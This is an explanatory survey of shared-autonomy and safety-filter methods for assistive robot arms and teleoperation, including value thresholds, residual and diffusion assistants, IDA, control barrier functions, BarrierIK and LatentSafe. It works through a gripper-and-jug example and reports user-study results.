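Suppose the designer makes hitting the jug much worse, so that forward is worth −992. Subtracting the lowest value gives the other four actions scores of 1,000, 999, 997 and 995. A tolerance of 0.2 now requires a score of only 800, and even 0.01 requires only 990, so the robot allows everything except the crash. To reject a push to the right, the designer would have to set the tolerance below 0.005. At the same tolerance as before, the larger penalty stops the robot from correcting the user's aim and leaves it preventing only the crash.

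The reverse happens when the choice of action matters little. Far from the jug, the values from left to right might be 8.0, 7.9, 7.8, 7.7 and 7.6. A tolerance of 0.2 then allows only left, so if the user pushes right, the robot moves left instead to gain 0.4 points. Unless all the values are equal, the rule rejects the worst action at every tolerance below 1.

The researchers chose this form because multiplying all the values by a constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which actions pass. The drawback is that a given tolerance can correspond to any number of points. A designer could instead accept every action within, say, five points of the best. The user could then push right in all three scenes but not hit the jug. But choosing that margin requires knowing what a point is worth, which is hard when a network has learned the values.

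### The Lunar Lander and quadrotor studies

The researchers tested the rule on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant couldn't see where the flags were. Its known reward penalised speed and tilt, and the final reward depended on whether the spacecraft landed between the flags. The first tests used simulated users with different faults.

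| Simulated user | Tolerance | Success alone | Success with help | Crashes alone | Crashes with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy: repeats its last action 85% of the time | 0.8 | 15.0% | 28.7% | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| Noisy: acts at random 30% of the time | 0.5 | 15.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% |
| Sensor: only fires side thrusters towards the site | 0.2 | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

With no user, the assistant succeeded in 2.6% of attempts and crashed in 15.6%. For the laggy and noisy users, the assistant prevented far more crashes than it added successes, probably because keeping the spacecraft upright doesn't require knowing where the flags are.

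Twelve people (average age 24) then played 30 attempts with help and 30 without. The researchers set the tolerance to 0.6 by judgement. They also gave the spacecraft tougher legs because the standard game was too hard. Every participant succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with help (p < .0001 for both effects across the group). *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) reports success rates between 30% and 80% for these participants.

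Every participant succeeded more often with the assistant than the assistant did alone, but also crashed more often (p < .01). The user's inputs indicated where to land, but some inputs that passed the threshold led to crashes. Participants found the help useful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent. They also felt that it steadied the spacecraft too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

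Whenever the player pressed no key, the tolerance dropped to 0 and the assistant flew the spacecraft by itself. Players who wanted to do nothing had to press an extra key. Taking over suits a falling spacecraft, but a user who lets go of a robot arm's joystick may want the arm to stop.

In the quadrotor study, four people flew a real drone using only the view from its camera. They had to land it on a pad with the camera facing one of four objects. The assistant was given the pad's location but not which object the camera had to face. Each person made 20 attempts with help and 20 without. Help significantly raised success and reduced crashes (p < .01 for both), with landings off the pad counted as crashes. The researchers call the evidence mainly anecdotal because the sample was small. As in the game, the person and assistant together crashed more often than the assistant alone.

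This study did not test overriding. The tolerance was 1 while the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the robot never changed an active command. People typically turned the drone towards the object and then let the assistant fly to the pad, which is closer to traded control.

### What triggers a change, and how far it goes

Later designs differ mainly in when they change the input and how large the change can be.

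| Design | What triggers a change | How far it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Value threshold | The input's value is too far below the best | To the nearest acceptable action, however far away |
| Smallest added correction | The user's own inputs would earn too little of a general reward | No fixed limit, but training penalises large corrections |
| Small scaled correction | Any input the assistant has learned to improve | A fixed maximum per command |
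| Partial diffusion | Every input | Probably not far, depending on one setting |
| Intervention on agreement between goals | The assistant's action scores higher for every possible goal | Complete replacement |
| Blending with a pretrained policy | Any difference between the user and the policy | From almost nothing to almost complete replacement |

#### Adding a correction to the input

In Schaff and Walter's method, the executed action is the user's input plus a correction, called a residual:

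a = u + a_r

Training makes the average size of a_r as small as possible, provided that the expected total reward J stays above a chosen level d. The reward covers only things every user would want, such as not crashing, so the assistant has no goal to infer. The software enforces the condition with a multiplier λ, by minimising:

E‖a_r‖ + λ(d − J)

λ rises while J is below d, which gives the reward more weight in training. Once J is above d, λ falls and training concentrates on leaving the user's inputs unchanged. At the table, a push to the left would need no correction, but a push into the jug would need a large one.

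The condition applies to the average over many attempts. If a clean attempt scores 0, a collision scores −100 and d is −5, then an assistant that hits the jug in 4% of attempts averages −4 and satisfies the condition.

An assistant needs many practice attempts, so Schaff and Walter trained theirs with simulated users. The choice of simulated user had a large effect. For Lunar Lander, they trained networks to imitate nine human players, including their mistakes. Without help, these imitations crashed in 99.6% of attempts. An assistant trained with a noisy simulated user reduced this to 48.1%, and one trained with the imitations reduced it to 1.5%. However, the imitations landed successfully in only 14.7% of attempts with the first assistant and 0.3% with the second.

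Real people did much better. Sixteen players using the assistant trained on imitations succeeded in 90% of attempts on average, and all of them improved significantly. The same assistant also helped when players had to reach a floating target instead of landing, although it had never trained on that task.

A simulated drone task gave weaker results. Of 16 people, 7 succeeded significantly more often with help and 11 crashed significantly less often. The assistant often overrode their commands to steady the drone, so more attempts ran out of time. The effect was more extreme with a laggy simulated user. An assistant trained with the same kind of user reduced crashes from 23.4% to 0.8%, but successes fell from 67.6% to 6.0%. In the table example, this would be like a robot protecting the jug by hardly letting the gripper move.

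In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) also add a correction to the user's command, but they multiply the correction by a fixed scale so the result can't move far from that command. They train the assistant in a digital twin, a simulation whose control and contact settings they adjust until the simulated arm's motion matches the real arm's.

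The twin also needs a simulated user, which the researchers build from less than five minutes of recorded teleoperation. The software finds recorded commands similar to the current one, picks one at random, favouring the closest, and replays the 5 to 15 commands that followed it. It also adds smooth random disturbances. Replayed commands always come from a person, whereas a network trained on so little data can produce strange commands once the assistant moves the arm somewhere new.

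Sixteen students teleoperated a real arm, using a smaller arm as the controller. Twelve novices meshed gears and inserted a peg, and four experienced operators threaded a nut, all with clearances under a millimetre. Assistance raised success rates, by up to 30% for the nut, and generally shortened the tasks. Participants also reported lower workload, but they knew which method they were using and had been told how the assistant would help, so their expectations may have influenced the workload ratings.

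In simulation, the researchers measured how much of each task the user and assistant completed.

| Task and simulated user | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Nut, replayed human commands | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Nut, noisy expert | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Nut, expert | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Peg, expert | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The assistant also helped simulated users it had not trained with, but it slightly hampered an expert on a task the expert could already do. Sha and colleagues list as a limitation that real users may change how they steer once they have help, while their simulated user doesn't.

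Limiting the size of the correction also reduces how much it can protect against harmful inputs. If the user commands a position 2 cm inside the jug and the correction can shift it by at most 0.5 cm, the arm will still hit the jug. A small correction is better suited to fine adjustments in the last centimetre of a grasp, such as lining up the fingers with a cup's handle.

#### Moving the input towards expert behaviour

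*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. The model learns from recordings of an expert program's actions as it pursues many different goals, with the goals removed. Given only the state and pure noise, it produces an action that the expert might take for some goal.

To keep the user involved, the software starts from the user's input and adds only some of the noise:

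noisy input = √ᾱ·u + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the software takes more noising steps. When ᾱ is 0.8, the result keeps 89% of the input and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.45. The network then removes the noise in the same number of steps, which moves the action towards what experts do.

The designer sets the share of noising steps between 0, which leaves the input unchanged, and 1, which erases it completely. In a test with two goals and a setting of 1, the machine went to each goal about half the time, whichever one the simulated user wanted. Yoneda and colleagues give an upper bound on the distance between the input and the executed action, which holds with a chosen probability and grows with the share of noising steps. They derive it for a slightly different type of diffusion, so it is better evidence for the trend than for any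 exact figure.

This approach should handle the two routes round the jug better than averaging. If experts always pass on the left or the right, the network has learned two separate groups of actions with nothing between them. A push straight ahead would tend to move towards one group, although which one may be random. But the approach can only help with aims that appear in the recordings. If the experts only fetched cups, the software would steer the user away from a jug they wanted to pour from.

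The software also changes good inputs. With the share at 0.2, an expert program's success rate at pushing a block to the correct target fell from 99.0% to 94.7%, while the rate for a noisy version of the same program rose from 62.3% to 75.7%.

Seventeen people tried the method on Lunar Lander. Their success rate rose from 1.8% to 32.4%, and their rate of crashing or flying out of bounds fell from 98.2% to 61.2%. Another test had 14 people use a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts. Their success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and their attempts were about 31% shorter.

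With help, people succeeded in 30–80%, 90% and 32% of Lunar Lander attempts in three studies. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because the spacecraft had tougher legs in the study of the threshold rule, and Schaff and Walter let people practise for longer than Yoneda and colleagues did.

#### Intervening only when every goal agrees

McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, keep a diffusion assistant but add a test of when to use it. For each possible goal g, the software compares the value of the assistant's action, a_c, with that of the user's input:

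A = average over goals of sign(Q(x, a_c | g) − Q(x, u | g))

The sign is +1 if the assistant's action is better and −1 if it is worse. The robot replaces the input only when A is 1, meaning that the assistant's action is better for every goal. The values come from an expert program that had access to the goal during training. In the table from the beginning, moving left is worth −5 for the red cup and −7 for the blue. Suppose the assistant's action is always to move left.

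| User's input | Possible goals | Left is better for | A | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Red cup, blue cup | Red cup only | 0 | Right |
| Forward, into the jug | Red cup, blue cup | Both | 1 | Left |
| Forward, into the jug | Red cup, blue cup, pouring from the jug | Both cups, but not pouring | 1/3 | Forward |

The robot never corrects a push towards the "wrong" cup, so a mistaken belief about the goal can't cause an override. The drawback, shown in the bottom row, is that once the list includes a goal for which touching the jug is right, the robot no longer protects the jug from any user, even one who wants a cup.

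The test ignores the size of an advantage, so the robot can also override the user when the advantage is tiny. If the gripper is far from both cups and every step subtracts a point, moving forward is slightly better than waiting, whichever cup the user wants. The arm would then move forward when the user pauses to think.

McMahan and colleagues prove that the method does at least as well as the user alone when the user is nearly perfect, and at least as well as the assistant alone when the user's actions are close to the worst possible. The theorem doesn't cover users in between, who are most likely to use such a system.

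Eight people performed better on Lunar Lander with IDA. They also reported more autonomy with IDA than with a diffusion assistant that acted all the time, and preferred IDA to both that assistant and unassisted control. In BRACE's later cursor study, IDA also beat unassisted control, but BRACE did better than IDA.

### Letting the user correct the robot

The robot can also do most of the work and leave the corrections to the user. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, start with a pretrained vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. The model controls the arm whenever the user is idle. When the user moves the stick, one of three rules applies: the user takes over completely, the robot averages the two commands equally, or the robot sets the model's share by how closely the commands agree:

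model's share = 1 / (1 + exp(−6·cos θ))

The angle θ is the difference in direction between the user's command and the model's. The model gets 99.8% of the control when the commands point the same way, half when they are at right angles, and 0.2% when they are opposite. This rule gives the user more control the more they disagree with the robot, whereas the threshold rule takes control away from a user whose input scores badly.

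Fourteen able-bodied people tested the rules in simulation, and 13 tested them on a real arm by stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. The researchers chose simulated tasks that differed from the model's training so that the model would often fail on its own.

| | Model alone | User alone | Takeover | Equal average | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
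| Success on the real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Time giving input, real arm | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |

All three rules had significantly higher success rates than the user alone on the real arm, but only the agreement rule did in simulation. Zhou and colleagues think equal averaging did badly there because one task required the user to push against the model for a long time, and an equal average lets the model cancel half of that effort.

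One man with quadriplegia, an experienced robot operator, also used the system at home with large joysticks that he moved with his shoulders. With help, he was 15.5% faster on the real arm and just as successful, but he reported a higher workload and preferred to steer unaided.

None of the three rules protects against a harmful input. In a takeover, the user can push the gripper straight into the jug. The agreement rule also fails in the earlier example, where the user and the robot steer round opposite sides of the jug. Their directions are at right angles, so the model's share is one half, which sends the gripper into the jug. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure and suggest reversing out by pushing directly against the model's motion.

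*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes a network trained to give the user control when the robot's policies for different goals disagree. The robot has a separate policy for each goal. The software represents each policy's suggested direction as a peak on a circle, narrower when the goal is more likely, and adds the peaks together. The reward favours following the robot's policy for the true goal when one direction stands out, and following the user's input when the policies point in different directions. Collisions incur a 10-point penalty.

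When the user is in front of the jug and the cups are equally likely, one policy points left and the other right, so the network learns to let the user choose. But each goal has only one policy. If the robot is sure that the user wants the red cup and the policy for that cup goes round the right of the jug, there is a single peak, and the reward favours the robot's route even if the user is steering left. The designer would have to supply a policy for each route to reveal the disagreement. Oh and colleagues' arbitration outperformed direct control, but they tested it only with simulated users.

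### When the learned score is wrong

The threshold rule and IDA both depend on accurate value estimates. A network learns those values from the states visited in training, so its estimates may be wrong in other states. McMahan and colleagues found that their value network did badly in unfamiliar states unless they started training attempts from random positions, and that these errors made IDA less effective.

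Suppose a carer moves the jug to a place where it never stood during training, and the network now gives moving forward a value of 9 instead of −12. The other values stay at 8, 7, 5 and 3. After subtracting the lowest value, the actions from left to right score 5, 4, 6, 2 and 0, and a tolerance of 0.2 requires at least 4.8. Only left and forward pass. If the user pushes slightly right, which would have missed the jug, the robot replaces that input with the nearest acceptable action, forward, and hits the jug. The rule doesn't account for how reliable the 9 is, so a stricter tolerance would only make the robot follow it more closely.

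Even an accurate value can be misleading, because it is based on the assumption that good actions will follow. A fast approach to the cup beside the jug may score well because an expert would brake in time, but a user who reacts slowly might not. The robot would then have to recognise the danger at a later step, while there was still room to stop.

Diffusion and residual assistants don't compare values when they act, but they can make similar errors. Yoneda and colleagues say their method has no specific way to handle users who reach states the experts never visited. They don't consider this a critical problem, because the corrections tend to bring the machine back to familiar states. That is reassuring for a gripper drifting off course in open space, but a gripper already one step from the jug may hit it before the corrections bring it back.

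## Blocking collisions with a safety filter

A robot that judges inputs by learned values can misjudge the jug as soon as someone moves it. A safety filter uses the jug's measured position instead. As the last step before the motors, it checks each command against fixed limits and changes it only as much as those limits require. It doesn't use the robot's belief about the user's goal.

### Checking the whole arm

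A typical filter repeats four steps many times a second. It models the arm and the obstacles as simple shapes, measures the gaps between them, works out how the command would change each gap, and finds the command closest to the original that keeps every gap large enough.

The shapes are often spheres and capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), because the distance between two of them is quick to calculate. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, use this formula for a robot part A and an obstacle O:

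d = ‖p_A − p_O‖ − (ρ_A + ρ_O)

Here p_A and p_O are the centres of the spheres, or the closest points on the capsules' centre lines, and the two ρ terms are the radii. Suppose the forearm is a capsule with a 5 cm radius and the jug is a sphere with a 9 cm radius. If the forearm's centre line passes 24 cm from the jug's centre, the gap is 10 cm.

A simple shape has to enclose the real object, so it also includes some empty space. Lee and colleagues model a box measuring 10 by 10 by 6 cm as a sphere 23 cm across. A similarly oversized shape around the jug could stop the user from reaching a cup right beside it. Several smaller shapes would fit the jug better, but each one adds distances to calculate.

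The filter also has to protect the parts of the arm that the user isn't steering. The joystick moves the gripper, and the software solves for joint angles that put the gripper in the right place (inverse kinematics). Those angles also determine where the elbow and forearm go. Suppose the red cup stands further back than the jug. The user steers the gripper past the jug with plenty of room, but as the arm straightens, the forearm swings into the jug. To prevent this, the filter needs to track a separate gap for each link of the arm and how fast each gap changes as each joint turns, which it calculates from the arm's geometry.

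An arm with seven joints can usually move its elbow while the gripper stays still, because holding the gripper's position and orientation takes only six joints. The filter can then lift the elbow over an obstacle without changing the gripper motion the user asked for. An arm with six joints generally can't do this, so the filter has to slow or divert the gripper. The gripper may seem to the user to stop for no reason, because the part about to hit something is further back on the arm.

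### A speed limit that tightens near the jug

Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a number, h, that is positive while the arm is within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a gap d and a safety margin m:

h = d − m

The filter restricts how quickly h can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

The designer chooses the rate k. Suppose k is 2 per second and the margin is 2 cm. When the gripper is 10 cm from the jug, h is 0.08 m, so the gripper can approach at no more than 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 m/s.

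| Distance to the jug | h | Fastest approach allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 8 cm | 0.16 m/s |
| 6 cm | 4 cm | 0.08 m/s |
| 4 cm | 2 cm | 0.04 m/s |
| 2 cm | 0 cm | 0 m/s |
| 1 cm | −1 cm | None: the gripper must retreat at 0.02 m/s or faster |

In the last row, the gripper is already inside the margin, perhaps because someone has moved the jug. The gripper then has to back away even if the user has let go of the joystick.

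The rule limits only motion that closes the gap. If c is the incoming command, the filter executes the action a that minimises

‖a − c‖²

while satisfying the rule for every gap. Suppose the jug is 4 cm straight ahead and the user's command is 0.20 m/s forward and 0.10 m/s left. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.04 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone, so the user can still steer round the jug.

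If h starts above zero and the arm executes every command exactly, h cannot fall below zero. An arm that approaches as fast as the rule allows slows down smoothly, and its 8 cm of room shrinks to about 1.1 cm after one second and 0.15 cm after two.

At a higher rate, the filter intervenes later but has to brake harder. At a rate of 10, the gripper could keep moving at 0.16 m/s until it was 3.6 cm from the jug, but it would then have to brake five times as hard as at a rate of 2. A low rate is gentler on the arm but slows the user down near every obstacle.

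The obstacle's speed also affects how fast the gripper can approach. If someone slides the jug towards the gripper at 0.10 m/s, the gripper can approach at only 0.06 m/s from 10 cm away. At 4 cm, it has to retreat at 0.06 m/s. Lee and colleagues' filter estimates obstacle speeds and accounts for them in this way.

### BarrierIK: filtering after the blend

*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier function to shared control of a robot arm. The system first averages the user's and the robot's targets for the gripper, giving the robot's less weight when the two are far apart. BarrierIK then applies the barrier rule while solving the inverse kinematics. This order matters because the average of two safe commands can be unsafe, as with the two routes round the jug, and a filter that checked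 each command separately would pass both.

BarrierIK searches for joint angles that bring the gripper close to the blended target, keep the motion smooth and stop the arm from hitting itself. The barrier rule is a constraint on this search, so better tracking can't make up for breaking it. For each obstacle, the rule applies to the closest link, which may be the forearm. The software merges the rules for all obstacles into one smooth formula that is at least as strict as the strictest of them.

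Filtering after the blend prevents the collision but doesn't settle the disagreement between the user and the robot. If they choose opposite sides of the jug, the gripper may stop 2 cm from the glass. Shifting weight to the user when the targets diverge should help, but BarrierIK considers only the next step, and Guler and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss patterns over a longer horizon.

#### A hard constraint against a soft penalty

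To test whether the hard constraint matters, Guler and colleagues compared BarrierIK with two similar solvers. One ignored obstacles, and the other penalized being close to them, so it could allow a collision if that improved its total score.

All three solvers followed the same preset paths in simulation. In one scene, the gripper had to pass through four openings in a shelf-like frame, along a path deliberately designed to cut into the frame's edges. In the other, three cylinders moved around the arm at up to 2.5 cm per second. The figures are averages over 40 runs. Joint jerk measures how abruptly the joints' acceleration changes, so lower values mean smoother motion.

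| Measure | Obstacles ignored | Soft penalty | BarrierIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, shelf | 44.1 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Collisions, moving obstacles | 13.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Position error, shelf | 2.0 cm | 4.9 cm | 4.3 cm |
| Joint jerk, shelf | 48.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |
| Joint jerk, moving obstacles | 45.6 | 33.6 | 54.5 |

BarrierIK did not reduce the average number of collisions with moving obstacles compared with the soft penalty. Its average was half a collision higher, but that difference is small next to the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that BarrierIK was worse. BarrierIK's contacts were less serious. Guler and colleagues report that it spent markedly less time in violation than the penalty solver in both scenes, and that its deepest overlaps were shallower, but the joints moved less smoothly.

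Guler and colleagues give two reasons why some violations remained even though the solver treats the constraint as absolute. BarrierIK moves the arm in separate steps, but the mathematical guarantee assumes continuous control. Its optimiser replaces the curved constraint with a straight-line approximation at each step, so a command can pass the check and still move the arm slightly beyond the limit. BarrierIK also doesn't estimate how fast obstacles are moving.

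The comparison may also be unfair to soft penalties. As written in the paper, the penalty is proportional to 1/(d² + δ), where δ is a small constant. It peaks when the arm first touches the obstacle and falls as the overlap deepens, because d² grows again, so it can push an arm that is already inside an obstacle further in. A penalty that kept rising as the overlap deepened might have done better.

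#### The ten-person study

Ten people used handheld virtual-reality controllers to make a simulated seven-jointed arm pick up three cubes in a cluttered scene and place them in a basket. They tried each of the three solvers with and without blended assistance, in random order, making five attempts per combination. An attempt failed if it took more than three minutes, involved too many collisions or left a cube outside the workspace.

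Success rates were around 80% for most combinations. Assistance with the soft penalty succeeded less often on average, and its success rate varied more. It looked faster than the others only because the times excluded its failed attempts.

Adding assistance to either of the other two solvers increased collisions. BarrierIK with assistance had fewer collisions than the other assisted solvers, but BarrierIK without assistance had the fewest. The paper does not claim that these differences are significant. The trend suggests that the blended assistance pulled the arm towards obstacles and that the filter undid only part of the effect. The participants also needed less help than a wheelchair user would, because their controllers let them set the gripper's position and orientation together, without switching between joystick modes.

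Some participants preferred to have neither assistance nor obstacle avoidance, and the others preferred assistance with BarrierIK. The abstract reports higher perceived safety and trust, less interference and an overall preference for assistance with the filter. However, the combined scores for workload, control, assistance and safety showed no significant difference between any two versions (all p > .05). With only ten participants, this doesn't show that the versions were equally demanding. Guler and colleagues call the patterns indicative trends.

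### When the arm doesn't follow the command exactly

A speed limit prevents a collision only if the arm keeps to it. A real arm may lag behind its command or carry a load that its software doesn't know about. Lee and colleagues deal with this by making the barrier rule stricter:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h + (1/ε)·‖∇h‖²

The term ‖∇h‖ measures how strongly joint movements affect the gap. The designer chooses ε, and a lower value means more caution. For a gripper moving straight at the jug in the simple example, ‖∇h‖ is 1, so the limit on approach speed becomes k·h − 1/ε. With k at 2, the gripper stops about 1.7 cm outside the margin when ε is 30, and 1 cm outside when ε is 50. On a real robot, the effect also depends on the arm's posture.

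With the extra term, h can still fall below zero, but the drop is guaranteed to stay within a bound that grows with the difference between the commanded and actual motion.

Lee and colleagues tested the filter on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 1.8 m tall and weighs about 100 kg. In simulation, they made the robot's parts 20% heavier than its controller assumed and had its hands follow circles that passed through its torso. Without a filter, the left hand went more than 5 cm into the torso. A standard barrier filter left about half the collisions, regardless of the rate. With the extra term and ε at 10, there were no collisions at rates up to 30 per second. At 35 and above, the commands became jittery near the limit and collisions returned.

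They then had a person teleoperate the real robot, moving paper cups past a box and into a basket. With ε at 30, the user commanded the hand towards the box four times, and the filter kept the hand clear each time. With ε at 50, the hand crossed the limit in all three trials, by up to 8 cm. That figure measures the overlap between the modelled shapes, and the sphere around the box was much larger than the box, so the hand didn't necessarily go 8 cm into the box.

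The two conditions used the same filter with one number changed. That number can't be calculated from the mathematics alone, because it depends on how much the real robot differs from its model. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with low values of k and ε and raising them gradually until the robot performs well enough. For a wheelchair arm, the designer should probably repeat the test with the heaviest object the arm will carry, since a full jug changes how the arm responds. Seven approaches to one box show that the setting matters, but they are too few to establish that 30 is safe in general.

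### Predicting where an input leads

The barrier rule is based on how fast a gap is closing now. A machine with momentum may require predicting further ahead, because it can reach a state from which no command will prevent a collision. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) do this by simulating the results of many possible inputs in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*.

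At each moment, their software takes about 10,000 inputs spaced evenly across the range the user could command. It predicts what would happen if the user held each one for the next 25 or 30 time steps. It then discards every input that leads to an unsafe state and executes the remaining one closest to the user's. This is a form of model predictive control whose only aim is to stay close to the user's input. The software learns a linear model of the machine's motion from recorded data, so a graphics processor can predict all the outcomes in parallel.

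For a gripper that moves exactly as commanded, the method gives a speed limit much like the barrier rule's. If the user holds a speed v for T seconds, the gripper travels v·T, so v can't exceed h/T. Looking half a second ahead therefore gives the same limit as the barrier rule with a rate of 2 per second. The methods differ when the machine keeps moving after the command changes, as a car does when it enters a bend too fast.

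The assumption that users hold their input constant also causes unnecessary overrides. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from the jug and the user pushes it forward at 0.30 m/s, planning to turn away after 0.2 seconds. The gripper would still be 4 cm from the jug when it turned, but the software predicts 15 cm of forward travel and slows it to 0.16 m/s. Broad and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes rejects inputs when the user was about to change course and would have stayed safe.

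The method can also alter safe inputs slightly, because it executes the nearest sample instead of the input itself. With one axis of control, 10,000 samples are so close together that the change is negligible. For a car with three axes, Broad and colleagues use 10,120 samples, which would be about 0.06 apart if spread evenly, on axes that are one or two units long. They give a maximum change of only 0.0002, but their formula divides the volume of the input space by the number of samples, which gives a distance only when there is one axis. With 10,000 samples, a two-axis joystick would be manageable, at 100 samples per axis, but a six-axis controller would have fewer than five per axis.

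Twenty people tried the system on a simulated balancing robot and a simulated race car. Their only task was to keep the robot upright and the car on the road, and they made ten attempts with each machine, with and without the filter. With the filter, they stayed safe significantly more often and for longer (p < .005 for both measures and both machines). They preferred having the filter and did not find it frustrating. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (2019), also tested safety-only assistance with 20 people. The assistance significantly improved their success rate at manoeuvres the software had no information about, and the results suggested that their own control skills improved too.

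The filter also changed how people drove. Broad and colleagues saw participants deliberately operate at the edge of safety, sometimes trying to make the filter fail. Without it, they were much more cautious. Participants knew that the computer might help but not how, and nothing real was at risk. If users of a real arm did the same, they would more often rely on the filter to prevent a collision, including in situations it handles badly.

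### Learning to prevent spills

A limit on distance doesn't prevent every kind of harm. An arm can stay clear of the jug and still spill the coffee it is carrying, and it is hard to write a formula for how coffee moves in a tilted cup. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces LatentSafe, a filter that learns such hard-to-specify limits from camera images. The filter has three learned parts.

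The first is a world model, a neural network that compresses the images into a list of numbers and predicts how these will change after each action. The second is a classifier that learns from labelled images to recognise a failure, such as sweets on the table. Its output, ℓ, is negative in a failure. The third part estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

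Here f(s, a) is the state that the world model predicts after action a. V is the lowest value ℓ will reach from now on if the robot always takes the safest action. Suppose ℓ is 0.5 now, but even the best action leads to a state where V is −0.2. Then V is also −0.2 in the current state, so a spill is unavoidable even though nothing has fallen out yet. The software learns V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more.

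When a command arrives, LatentSafe predicts the next state and checks its V. If V is above a threshold, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, it executes the action that the filter rates as safest. The threshold is above zero to leave room for errors and delay.

#### The sweets and the blocks

Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter on 1,300 recordings of a robot arm with an open bag of sweets. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it grasped the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled. A person then teleoperated the arm. Sharply lifting the closed end of the bag emptied the sweets onto the table when the filter was off, but the filter overrode the same movement when it was on, and the sweets stayed in. The filter also slowed the arm when the person swung the bag from side to side, and did not intervene when they picked it up by the open end. These demonstrations show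 that the filter can work with a human operator, but they don't include success rates.

In these tests, trained programs controlled the arm. A program that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet, and the other was 24% of the bag. A well-trained program spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without the filter, so the filter didn't worsen its performance.

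In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the other two, but not knock them over. The robot's control program was penalized in training for toppling blocks, but it still toppled them in 36% of 50 attempts because the reward for lifting the block offset the penalty. LatentSafe reduced this to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, LatentSafe classified the fall as unavoidable 14 time steps before the blocks were down.

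LatentSafe overrides the user less gently than a barrier function, which makes the smallest change sufficient for safety. At the last moment, LatentSafe discards the user's command and steers away from failure as strongly as it can. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on assisted racing, compares this kind of last-resort filter with one designed around the human driver. Nakamura and colleagues suggest searching for safe actions closer to the user's command.

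#### What the learned filter has not seen

LatentSafe still prevented spills when Nakamura and colleagues changed the colour of the bag or the background. It failed with two varieties of another sweet, which came in stiffer bags. With one of them, the filter started to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. The researchers think the image network recognised the new bags as similar to the original ones, but the world model had never learned how the new bags would move.

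Gaps in the training data can also make the filter too cautious. In a simulated driving test, the researchers omitted right turns from the data. The filter then treated a collision as unavoidable whenever the car had to turn right to avoid it, even though the car was able to turn right.

Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation has no formal assurances, since errors in any of its three parts could affect the result. For the jug, a distance filter is the safer choice because the designer can describe the obstacle geometrically. The designer could add a learned filter for spills, which would need recordings of them, ideally with a range of cups and drinks.

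### Missing objects, delays and conflicting limits

Even a distance-based filter can protect the jug only if it has the jug's position. In BarrierIK's tests, the software had models of all the simulated obstacles. Lee and colleagues located their box with QR markers. Neither study shows whether a camera on a wheelchair arm would find an unmarked glass jug, and many cameras have trouble detecting clear glass. Once the gripper holds the red cup, the filter must also model the cup as part of the arm, because the cup can hit the jug even when the fingers are well clear of it.

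An outdated position has a similar effect. If the camera's estimate is half a second old and someone is sliding the jug towards the gripper at 0.10 m/s, the jug is 5 cm closer than the filter calculates, which is more than a 2 cm margin can cover.

A delay in sending commands can cause a collision even when only the gripper is moving. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from the jug, approaching at the limit of 0.16 m/s, and keeps that speed until the next command arrives. After half a second, it has moved 8 cm and reached the margin. After 0.7 seconds, it has hit the jug. BarrierIK and Broad and colleagues' filter ran between 60 and 100 times a second, so slow cameras and remote connections are more likely causes of delay than calculation time. A designer can allow for a known delay with a larger margin or a lower rate, but both make it harder to reach a cup near the jug.

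The limits can also contradict each other. If the gripper is 1 cm from the jug on one side and 1 cm from a wall on the other, the barrier rule requires it to move away from both at 0.02 m/s, which no command can do. Joint limits can cause the same problem, because the arm may only be able to move away from the jug by bending the elbow further than it goes.

Lee and colleagues did not encounter this problem in their tests, and they attribute this to their humanoid's many spare joints. For robots with fewer joints, they suggest letting the solver break a limit, subject to a penalty. This usually produces a usable command but gives up the general guarantee, because the limit is no longer strict when space is tightest. The designer would then need to decide which limit should give way first, since pressing against a wall may be better than knocking over the jug.

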